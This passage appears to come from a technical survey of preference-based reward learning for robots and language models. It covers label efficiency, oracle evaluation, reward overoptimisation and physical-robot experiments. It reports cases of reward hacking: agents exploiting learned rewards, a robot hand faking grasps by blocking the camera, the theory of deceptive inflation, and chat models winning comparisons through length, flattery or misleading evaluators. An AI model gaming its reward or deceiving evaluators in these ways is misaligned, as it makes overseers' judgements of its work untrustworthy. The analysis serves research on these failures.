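PEBBLE was designed to need fewer labels by reusing old experience and letting the robot explore before anyone judges it. On simpler tasks, it needed few enough for people to provide them. Lee and colleagues taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, where the 2017 method had used 900. They also taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. None took more than an hour of human time. However, the two backflip experiments differ in many ways besides the number of answers, and in both the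 researchers were the judges.

Another way to save labels is semi-supervised learning, in which the reward model labels some pairs itself. A robot's replay buffer holds huge numbers of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the current reward model to predict which of two such clips a person would prefer. If the predicted probability is at least 99% (99.9% on some tasks), the program adds the prediction to the training data as though a person had given it.

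A label that the model generates itself teaches it little, because the label repeats the model's own prediction. If the model predicted the label with probability 0.99, training on it pushes the two scores apart by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an answer predicted with probability 0.5. But these labels need no work from the teacher, and Park and colleagues use four such pairs for every pair the teacher labelled, then discard those whose predictions fall below a confidence threshold. Together, the remaining labels push the model towards definite predictions on clips like those in its training data. They can also make it more confident in its mistakes, which is why the threshold has to be so high.

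SURF's other technique is cropping. The program cuts a random piece from each of two clips that a person has compared, and uses the pieces as a new example with the same answer. A person who prefers one three-second clip to another would probably also prefer most two-second pieces of the first to most two-second pieces of the second. Both pieces must have the same length, because the model adds up rewards over time. The assumption fails when a single moment decided the answer. If the robot fell at the end of the rejected clip, a piece from the beginning shows nothing wrong, but the program still labels it as worse.

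With a few hundred synthetic answers on a robot-arm task, SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a different semi-supervised method on Atari games, but it hardly reduced the number of answers needed and made training less stable. They wondered whether it was unsuited to the games' graphics or to rewards that jump suddenly between similar images. Park and colleagues report that SURF also helps when the agent learns from images, though they tested it on simulated robots.

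Hejna and Sadigh took their extra data from other tasks. A reward model that has learned what it looks like to open a window should need fewer answers to learn about doors. They used a technique called meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\psi$ that adapt quickly. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the comparisons for an earlier task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, pretraining minimises

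$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\right)$$

The expression inside the outer brackets is the model after one training step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$. Pretraining therefore favours weights that do well after a little further training, even if they don't do well on any task without it. Each time a batch of answers arrives on a new task, the program resets the model to these weights and refits it to all the answers so far. A version that instead continued training from the previous fit did worse.

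After pretraining on ten tasks, the method learned almost all of six new robot-arm tasks with a twentieth of the answers that PEBBLE had used. For the drawer, that would cut 28 hours to less than an hour and a half. But pretraining needs its own comparisons, which a program generated from known rewards in these experiments. Hejna and Sadigh point out that existing policies could supply them too, since a policy trained to open windows is better at opening windows than one trained to push blocks. The saving is greatest for someone who wants to teach the same robot many related tasks.

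| Method | Task | Answers | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Backflip | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips |
| PEBBLE | Backflip | 50 | Researchers | Backflip |
| 2017 method with a newer algorithm | Three walking and running tasks | 1,400 or 2,100 | Oracle | Worse than training on the true reward |
| PEBBLE | The same three tasks | 1,400 | Oracle | As good as training on the true reward |
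| PEBBLE | A robot-arm task | A few hundred | Oracle | About 50% success |
| SURF | The same task | A few hundred | Oracle | About 100% success |
| PEBBLE | Six robot-arm tasks | One twentieth of its earlier maximum | Oracle | No useful policy |
| Few-shot preference learning | The same six tasks | The same number | Oracle, also for ten earlier tasks | Near 100% success on almost all |

These savings can't simply be multiplied together. SURF's gain comes on top of PEBBLE's, but few-shot preference learning replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, and none of these experiments combined it with SURF's automatic labels.

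Other methods obtain comparisons without asking a person to make each one. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) has a pretrained model label the pairs first and sends only the doubtful ones to the oracle. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) uses the moments when a supervisor takes over from a self-driving agent. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover was presumably worse than a stretch without one, provided the supervisor was no stricter during the first than during the second. The stretch before a single takeover can therefore be compared with many stretches without one. However, the supervisor has to watch the whole drive, so this makes sense mainly where someone would be watching anyway.

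### Whether an oracle's answers count as human feedback

Almost every large saving in the table comes from experiments without people. Zhu and colleagues say that, because of the cost, most preference research in robotics uses an oracle, a program that answers in place of a person, and brings in people only for small demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. Park and colleagues call human teachers ideal but say that using them makes it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively. Researchers therefore mostly measure how many questions they put to a program, although their aim is to save human time.

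Using an oracle in place of human labellers can hide how much effort labelling takes. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the efficiency of human labelling with an oracle that compares each observation with the one immediately after it. The oracle can tell which has the higher reward even if they differ by a fraction of a degree in one joint, but a person looking at two such images would often see no difference.

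B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, was designed to make the oracle more like a person. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The simulated teacher prefers the first clip with a probability given by the logistic function of

$$\beta\left(\sum_i \gamma^{T-i}r^1_i-\sum_i \gamma^{T-i}r^2_i\right)$$

where $r^1_i$ and $r^2_i$ are the true rewards at step $i$ of the two clips and $T$ is the last step. A small $\beta$ makes the teacher inconsistent. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes it short-sighted, in the sense that it judges a clip mostly by how it ends. With $\gamma=0.9$ and clips of 50 steps, the first step counts for only 0.6% as much as the last. The teacher also reverses its answer at random with a fixed probability, and it skips questions when there is too little reward in the clips to judge.

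According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, both the 2017 method and PEBBLE performed well in B-Pref only when the teacher made no errors, and they got significantly worse as its answers became more random. The effect of errors depends on the task. In Ibarz and colleagues' tests, mistakes at the rate humans make them did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes are also easier to deal with than consistent ones, because they tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. The Pong annotators who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring would have kept giving misleading answers however many clips they saw. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher is closer to this consistent kind of error, since its bias is the same every time, but it cannot represent a person who wants something other than the official reward.

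An oracle can also make the problem too hard. If it always picks the clip with the higher total reward, its answers don't show how close the choice was, whereas people's answers can, because people hesitate and disagree more over close choices. Zhu and colleagues cite work arguing that this lack of noise makes true preferences harder to learn. Zhou and Biyik's oracle makes more errors on close choices, but in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so it makes any method built on that assumption look better than it would with human answers.

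Few studies directly compare oracles with human teachers. In the 2017 results on robots, training with people took at most twice as many answers as training with an oracle, but there is little reason to expect the same of newer methods that amplify the answers they get. SURF, for instance, multiplies the teacher's mistakes as well as the correct answers.

The most recent evidence is not very encouraging. Zhou and Biyik also tried their five methods on labels from crowd-sourced annotators, and none predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators, since their own method assumes a single set of preferences. The ten-person test of PAWS went better, and it used 50 comparisons per task, which is a realistic number to ask of someone with a new robot.

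### How the costs differ for text

Reading written answers usually takes longer than watching two-second clips. Reading two 200-word answers at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds, about 25 times as long as one of the 2017 comparisons, and checking whether the answers are true takes longer still. Despite the extra time, the rater's choice still provides at most one bit of information.

The wage can differ even more. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over, but it may take a programmer to compare two pieces of code and a doctor to compare two pieces of medical advice. At the minimum wage of 2017, a comparison of clips cost about 0.7 cents. If an expert earns $50 an hour and spends 100 seconds on a comparison, it costs about $1.40, or nearly 200 times as much. At that price, it is worth reducing the number of labels well past the point where further reductions would stop being worthwhile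 for Atari. Some robot tasks, such as surgical stitching, would presumably need expert judges too.

A pretrained language model can write two fluent answers to any prompt within seconds, so raters have something worth comparing from the first day and can work through a large batch without waiting for the model to improve. A robot that starts from scratch, by contrast, has to practise between rounds of questions. In a simulator, this practice takes only computing time, and many copies of the robot can practise at once. A single physical robot that needed as much practice as the Atari agents of 2018 would have to run continuously for 39 days, and people would spend about nine hours of that time comparing clips.

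## How agents exploit a learned reward

A reward model built from few human comparisons takes little human effort, but people never check most of its scores. Some of these scores are bound to be too high, and reinforcement learning favours behaviour with a high score whether or not people would agree with the score.

An agent can exploit a learned reward for four reasons. People may never have compared anything like what the policy ends up doing. The reward model may rely on the wrong feature of the clips they did compare. People may be unable to see what matters in the clips. Finally, training may optimize a roughly accurate reward more than its accuracy justifies. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies, and collecting more comparisons helps with only some of them.

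### Answers that stop too early

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their agent on comparisons collected only at the start of training. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Early in training, a Pong agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little evidence that getting it past the opponent is good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. If the reward depends only on not losing points, an agent can maximize it by keeping a volley going forever.

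Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped training it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the model had been trained on the full schedule of answers, including answers about skilled play, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

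Ibarz and colleagues link these loopholes to timing. Their models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong time. For example, picking up a key might be worth 1, while the model gives 0.1 for each of the ten steps before the pickup and nothing for the pickup itself. The true and predicted rewards both total 1 in a clip that contains the whole approach and the pickup, so only a clip that starts or ends partway through that sequence can reveal the mistake. An agent that hovers just short of the key for 1,000 steps would collect a predicted reward of 100 without ever picking up the key.

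The team had checked the reward models' predictions against the game score and found reasonable agreement in most games, but only for the behaviour of the policy trained alongside each model. A new agent makes different mistakes as it learns, and the comparisons used to train the model did not cover them.

### An accurate model of the wrong thing

More data alone may not fix the reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. They had an oracle compare every pair of 324 simulated runs, produced by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

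The first task, Reacher, requires a two-jointed arm to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the oracle's answer on new runs, how highly it scored the two policies, and how often the policies succeeded.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
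|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted reward, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted reward, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The reward model was at fault, because it predicted a higher reward for the worse policy on all of these tasks. On another task, running with the Half-Cheetah robot, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time. But there the predicted reward was 191 for that policy and 816 for the better one, so the reward model ranked them correctly and reinforcement learning had failed to maximise the learned reward. Anyone with a good policy to compare against can use the same test.

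In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model had learned a small positive weight for it. Even a small weight matters if the policy can make the feature large. For example, if a typical speed in the data is 5 and each unit adds 0.01 to the reward, speed usually contributes 0.05, but spinning at 500 contributes 5.

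In Feeding, nearly all the runs in the training data approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth was nearly the same as the ordinary distance. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative and keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

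Removing irrelevant inputs helped in Reacher, where performance got worse almost linearly with the number left in. It didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the model needed. Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all of this information but failed to combine it. The model did much better once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just happened, though that input supplies much of what the model was supposed to learn.

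More comparisons raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 1%. When the oracle's answers were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, about 3% were wrong, and policies got much worse even though the reward model's test accuracy stayed as high as before. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

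Misleading features can still be a problem when the agent is given the true reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this example to distinguish an agent that learns the wrong goal from a reward model that learns the wrong reward.

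### Why a low average error is not enough

A short calculation shows how an accurate reward model can produce a terrible policy. Let $R$ be the true total reward of a trajectory and $\hat R$ the predicted one. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat R$. The *regret* of $\hat\pi$ is the true reward it loses compared with $\pi^*$. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a predicted reward as $\pi^*$, its regret can't exceed the sum of the prediction errors on the two policies:

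$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left|\hat R-R\right|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left|\hat R-R\right|$$

Both errors on the right are averages over what the policies do, whereas a test set measures the average error over the runs that people compared. Suppose one run in 10,000 in the test data shows a spinning arm, and the model overrates spinning by 100. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, but if the policy only spins the arm, the last term is 100. Even an average error of 0.001 doesn't rule this out, because spinning might make up only one run in 100,000.

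The guarantee holds again if the policy stays near the data. If neither policy produces any trajectory more than ten times as often as the data contains it, each error on the right is at most ten times the average error. This is a good reason to limit how far a policy can move from the data, but the limit has to hold in practice. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the comparison data, then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the difference was large. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and results got worse. They concluded that the agent had exploited errors in the added network too.

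Learned rewards don't always fail this badly. In Zhou and Biyik's 2026 simulations, they worked almost as well as the true reward. But there too, predicting the oracle's answers more accurately did not clearly improve the policies.

### What the person cannot see

In all of Tien and colleagues' tests, the oracle had exact information about what had happened, whereas people usually watch through a camera. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on camera, and the people comparing clips accepted it as one. The reward model had correctly learned what they approved of. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

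Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. A person sees observations $\vec o$ but not the underlying states $\vec s$, and has a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about which states could have produced them. She compares clips by the return she expects under that belief. If the same states always produce the same observations, ordinary preference learning recovers

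$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec o)}\left[G(\vec s\,')\right]$$

where $\vec o$ is what she sees when $\vec s$ happens and $G$ is the true return. The agent then maximises how good its behaviour looks, even with unlimited comparisons.

Suppose a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and 70% of attempts at a real grasp succeed. The robot can instead fake a grasp, which always produces the same picture as a real one. It can also grasp the object and then turn it towards the camera, which proves that the grasp is real but takes extra time worth 0.05. The table shows the true average value of each policy, and how good it looks to a person who believes that 90% or 60% of apparent grasps are real.

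| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 60% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Grasp it and turn it to the camera | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fake the grasp | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Training on a trusting person's comparisons produces the fake grasp. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the person overestimates the policy more than they would overestimate the best policy, so it looks better. Training on a more sceptical person's comparisons produces a robot that displays every grasp. This is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some true reward so that the person underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues prove that, if observations are deterministic, a policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not the true reward must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal policy that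 does not maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$. In this example, the ordinary grasp looks worse than the fake however sceptical the person is, because it produces the same picture less often.

The result carries over to inverse preference learning and DPO, which fit the same misleading answers.

If the learning algorithm knew the person's belief, it could correct for some of this. In four small simulated examples about installing software, an algorithm with that knowledge found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. But the comparisons may not contain all the information the algorithm needs. If a person is 90% sure that an apparent grasp is real, only $0.9g+0.1f$ can be inferred from their choices, where $g$ is the value of a real grasp and $f$ that of a fake. The values $g=1$ and $f=0$ give 0.9, but so do $g=0$ and $f=9$, so even unlimited comparisons from this camera angle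 can't show whether the person values real grasps or fake ones. OpenAI's white lines solved this by making real and fake grasps look different.

The reward model can also lack information that the person has. In one Feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues removed the reward model's inputs about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had those inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without them. A policy can therefore succeed with less information than the reward model needs to judge it, so giving both networks the same inputs, as is usual, may be a mistake.

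### Optimising too hard

The remaining cause is easiest to measure with text, because a language model's reference policy is a natural starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the *gold* reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. When the researchers optimised GPT-3 models against a small reward model, the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

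They measured how far a policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is its divergence from the starting policy. One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The other is reinforcement learning. The gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

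The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

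Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty gave no better gold reward at a given divergence, so it had little more effect than stopping training early. The team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

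Some disappointment is unavoidable even if the reward model has no systematic fault. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a predicted score of $\hat x$, the average true reward is

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every predicted gain is real, and the other half comes from picking answers whose scores were too high by chance. But under these assumptions, harder optimisation never lowers the true reward, so the actual decline must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data. Harder optimisation is a problem mainly because it increases the effect of other faults.

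Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of human data. They prove that, in a simplified model, no policy can gain more than

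$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of the true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation can't help unless there are more comparisons. Adding comparisons also has rapidly diminishing returns. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the data limit by only 14%. The general form closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model made the comparisons.

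This rule doesn't transfer directly to robots, though one like it would be useful. The proof assumes that each response's value is independent of the others, so comparing two backflips would provide no information about a third. Reward models for robots are useful because they generalise from one clip to another, but Tien and colleagues' spinning arm shows that this generalisation is also a source of error. A small KL budget is also impractical for an agent that starts from random behaviour.

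### How far feedback during training helps

The standard remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, the score still dropped for a while before recovering, even as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparison labels contained mistakes.

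Their labelling schedule may explain why this worked. In a late round of training, the annotator compared roughly five pairs of clips. If a trick takes up a tenth of the agent's time, there is a 65% chance that it appears in at least one of those ten clips, and a 99% chance within five rounds. An agent usually has to repeat a trick to raise the predicted reward a great deal, so the trick soon appears in the clips. After the annotator marks it as worse, the reward model changes and no longer rewards it.

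Atari was a favourable place to try this because most of the experiments used a synthetic oracle that read the true score, so a misleading picture couldn't fool it, and the games could restart after any disaster. But even an oracle that sees everything doesn't guarantee a good policy. Tien and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 rounds of training and new comparisons. After each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy and had the oracle compare them with each other and with the earlier runs. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy stayed poor. They describe this as a preliminary test, but it contradicts the idea that online feedback is sufficient. The single agent in Driss and colleagues' 2025 navigation task also stayed stuck despite new answers.

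Online feedback should work less well when the harm is rare. The full schedule in the 2018 experiments covered 12,600 clips, not counting the initial batch. If one clip in 10,000 shows a robot hitting someone, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12,600 does. If one appears, the answer about it is one among thousands and may have little effect on a reward model that allows for mistaken answers. A policy can cause such harm without gaining any reward from it, so training may not make the harm more common and easier to spot.

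Harm can also occur after a clip ends. An annotator who watches a robot for 1.7 seconds may see it put a glass on a shelf, but not see the glass fall a minute later. More clips of the same length won't help unless people recognise that the glass is too close to the edge. Longer clips would help, but people would need more time to watch them.

Online feedback can correct a mistake only if the person giving it can notice the mistake. If the mistake is hidden, extra comparisons can make things worse. Every time someone prefers the fake grasp to a real attempt that fails, the reward model is trained to score the fake higher. OpenAI needed a better view of the scene to correct this.

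Human labels come too late to prevent irreversible harm, because an annotator can mark a behaviour as bad only after the agent has done it. Ibarz and colleagues' agent played the equivalent of 22 hours of Atari between one labelling session and the next. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot in somebody's kitchen could break a lot before anyone looked at its clips. Preventing the first accident requires something else, such as a limit on force or a person who can stop the robot.

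### Chat models have different loopholes

Chat models can also exploit a learned reward, for example by writing longer answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models kept closer to their reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. If raters like answers that agree with them, a model can also win comparisons through flattery, by agreeing whether or not the raters are right.

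Raters can read all of a written answer, so camera angles aren't a problem, but raters may not check whether the answer is true. When an agent uses software tools, they see less of what it did. Lang and colleagues point out that users of ChatGPT don't see the web pages it has read but can still give its answers a thumbs up. They also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited time.

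Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a guard against exploiting the reward model. It suppresses gibberish well because it keeps rare behaviour rare, but it is much less effective against bad habits that are common in human writing. If a tenth of the reference model's answers already flatter the user, and flattery earns 2 extra points of reward, the share of flattering answers rises to 45% at $\beta=1$.

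A robot trained from scratch has no such protection, so it can learn behaviour as strange as the spinning arm. Pretraining the policy on demonstrations would make spinning very unlikely. It might do less to prevent the fake grasp, because the hand moves almost as it would in a real grasp and only has to stop a few centimetres short of the object.

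## Comparisons on physical robots

Clips of a real robot are no harder to compare than clips of a simulated one, but they are much harder to collect. A simulator can run fifty copies of a robot at once and instantly return them all to their starting positions. When a real robot arm drops a slice of toast, someone has to put it back on the tray, and a robot learning to peel potatoes needs unpeeled potato for every attempt.

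A policy that acts almost at random is harmless in Atari but can cause damage on a physical robot. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *OHP-RL* of unstable contacts, stress on the machine and irreversible failures. Kim and colleagues add that early exploration can also endanger users who give feedback while the robot learns.

A video also shows where a knife is but not how hard it presses, and it may not show where a gripper touches an object. The 2017 team deleted the torque penalty in simulation, but doing so doesn't help on a physical robot, because a real gearbox wears out whether or not the raters can see the strain.

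Researchers usually deal with these problems by training in a simulator and transferring the policy, by learning from recorded trials, or by having a person stand by to take over.

### Acrobatic flight learned in a simulator

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a 220-gram drone to fly consecutive powerloops, which are vertical circles. Training took 30 million simulated steps, equivalent to about a week of continuous flight at the real drone's rate of 50 commands a second.

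Their method, REC, trains five reward networks. For each clip, the program adds up the networks' average scores to get a mean $\mu$, and adds up the variance between the networks to get $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both values of $\sigma$ are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it falls to 64%, because the networks disagree too much for the gap to mean a great deal. The drone also earns a bonus for flying where the networks disagree, and before each refit the program resets the network that predicted the newest answers worst.

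With 1,000 answers from a synthetic oracle, REC reached an average score of 382 under the oracle's hand-written reward. A standard preference method reached 239, and a policy trained directly on the reward reached 432. Each average covers three runs, and the runs varied widely (standard deviations of 81, 158 and 191), so the ranking is uncertain.

One person then judged 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and couldn't decide on 64 of them, which left 1,000 answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew powerloops on the real drone without further training, as did the policies from the other three training runs, which included the standard preference method. The flights show that behaviour learned from comparisons can transfer to a real drone, but not that REC transfers better. The drone also learned to fly a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons,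 though nobody had written a reward for it.

The annotator had designed the powerloop reward but agreed with it on only 60.7% of the pairs, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward, which does not capture smoothness, timing or overall impression. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement may come from the annotator. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and the study did not measure how often the same person would give the same answer twice. The annotator also couldn't see how much energy the drone used or how fast it was rotating about its axes, and a loop looks different from different angles.

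This approach needs a good simulator. Engineers can model a drone's flight well, but a knife moving through soft, uneven produce is much harder to simulate, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Peel with a Knife*.

### Learning from recorded trials

Lin and colleagues therefore worked with real vegetables. People steered a robot arm through 50 to 200 peeling strokes, and a policy learned to imitate them. An expert graded the thickness of the peel for every half-second of each stroke and gave each stroke an overall score. The reward model learned to predict these grades from images and force readings, so it had some information about contact that video lacks.

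A second network then learned small corrections to the policy's actions by imitating the recorded strokes, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward. PAWS applies similar weights to whole clips, but here the weights could vary within a stroke because the expert had graded every half-second.

The robot succeeded in all ten trials on cucumbers, on apples and on potatoes. The corrections improved performance by up to 40%, but each test of them used only five trials. Lin and colleagues call the method preference-based, but a single expert graded the peels on a fixed scheme and nobody compared one peel with another. Grading this way avoids much of the inconsistency that usually makes ratings unreliable.

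In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare robot trials on separate criteria, such as hygiene and speed, rather than judge which trial was better overall. In one trial, a robot picks up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator could reasonably call either trial better overall. On the toast task, the annotators chose the criteria themselves. They made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of trials and used 41 different names for the criteria.

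The reward model learns to score a trial on each criterion, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then trains on all the recorded trials, good and bad, with each trial's scores as an extra input. It learns how a fast but careless trial differs from a slow and careful one, and a user can later request high scores on every criterion. The robot then records new trials for people to compare, and the cycle repeats. On the real robots, the reward model took the name of each criterion as input, but in simulation it had a separate output for each criterion and needed no names.

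The table gives success rates over 20 trials per method on a real Franka arm. The "overall" column gives the rates for a policy trained on ordinary comparisons, using about as many answers as the freeform method received.

| Task | Pairs compared, freeform | Imitating demonstrations | Also imitating successful trials | Overall comparisons | Freeform comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
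| Plating toast | 295 | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 250 | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The freeform method beat the next best method by 38 percentage points. Ordinary comparisons, the standard method, did no better on average than imitating successful trials, which requires only a success label for each trial. This is a poor result, given that annotators answered more than a thousand questions on three of the four tasks.

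Each freeform answer also took about half as long, because annotators could give several after watching two videos once. But a pair judged on five criteria still takes nearly three times as long as a pair judged on one.

The policy learns to reproduce recorded trials, so it doesn't exploit errors in the reward model as the spinning arm did. But the user has to choose the target scores, and Torne and colleagues found it hard to set them high enough for good behaviour without exceeding the highest score in the data.

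### Treating a takeover as a comparison

A person can also watch the robot while it learns and take control when it is about to do something wrong. Mo and colleagues record each takeover as a comparison, in which the person's action $a_p$ was better than the action $a_w$ that the policy had just proposed. They then add a term to the policy's training loss:

$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\right)$$

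Here $a$ is the action the policy would now take in the same state. Minimising this term moves $a$ towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. A separate network learns the weight $\beta(s)$, which lies between 0 and 1. In states where people have intervened, the target for the weight is the logistic function of $Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a)$, the estimated advantage of the person's action over the policy's current one. As the policy improves relative to the person, the target falls and old corrections have less influence. In other states, training pushes the weight towards zero.

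The policy also learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects success. The table shows success rates on a Franka arm after training, when no person helps the robot. SILRI also combines reinforcement learning with interventions, but it imitates what the person did. HG-DAgger uses only imitation, and HACO learns from interventions without a task reward.

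| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI | HG-DAgger | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 26% | 6% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 12% | 4% |

OHP-RL clearly outperforms SILRI only on the ball task. Mo and colleagues do not report the total number of labels, but they show that people intervened less often as training went on.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence for treating takeovers as comparisons. On the sandbag task, operators moved the arm out of unsafe areas but did not bring it closer to the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. These takeovers were poor demonstrations of how to move a sandbag, but they still showed that the operator's action was better than the robot's plan. But the comparisons were not enough by themselves. Without reinforcement learning on the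 success reward, OHP-RL pressed the bell correctly in only 34% of trials.
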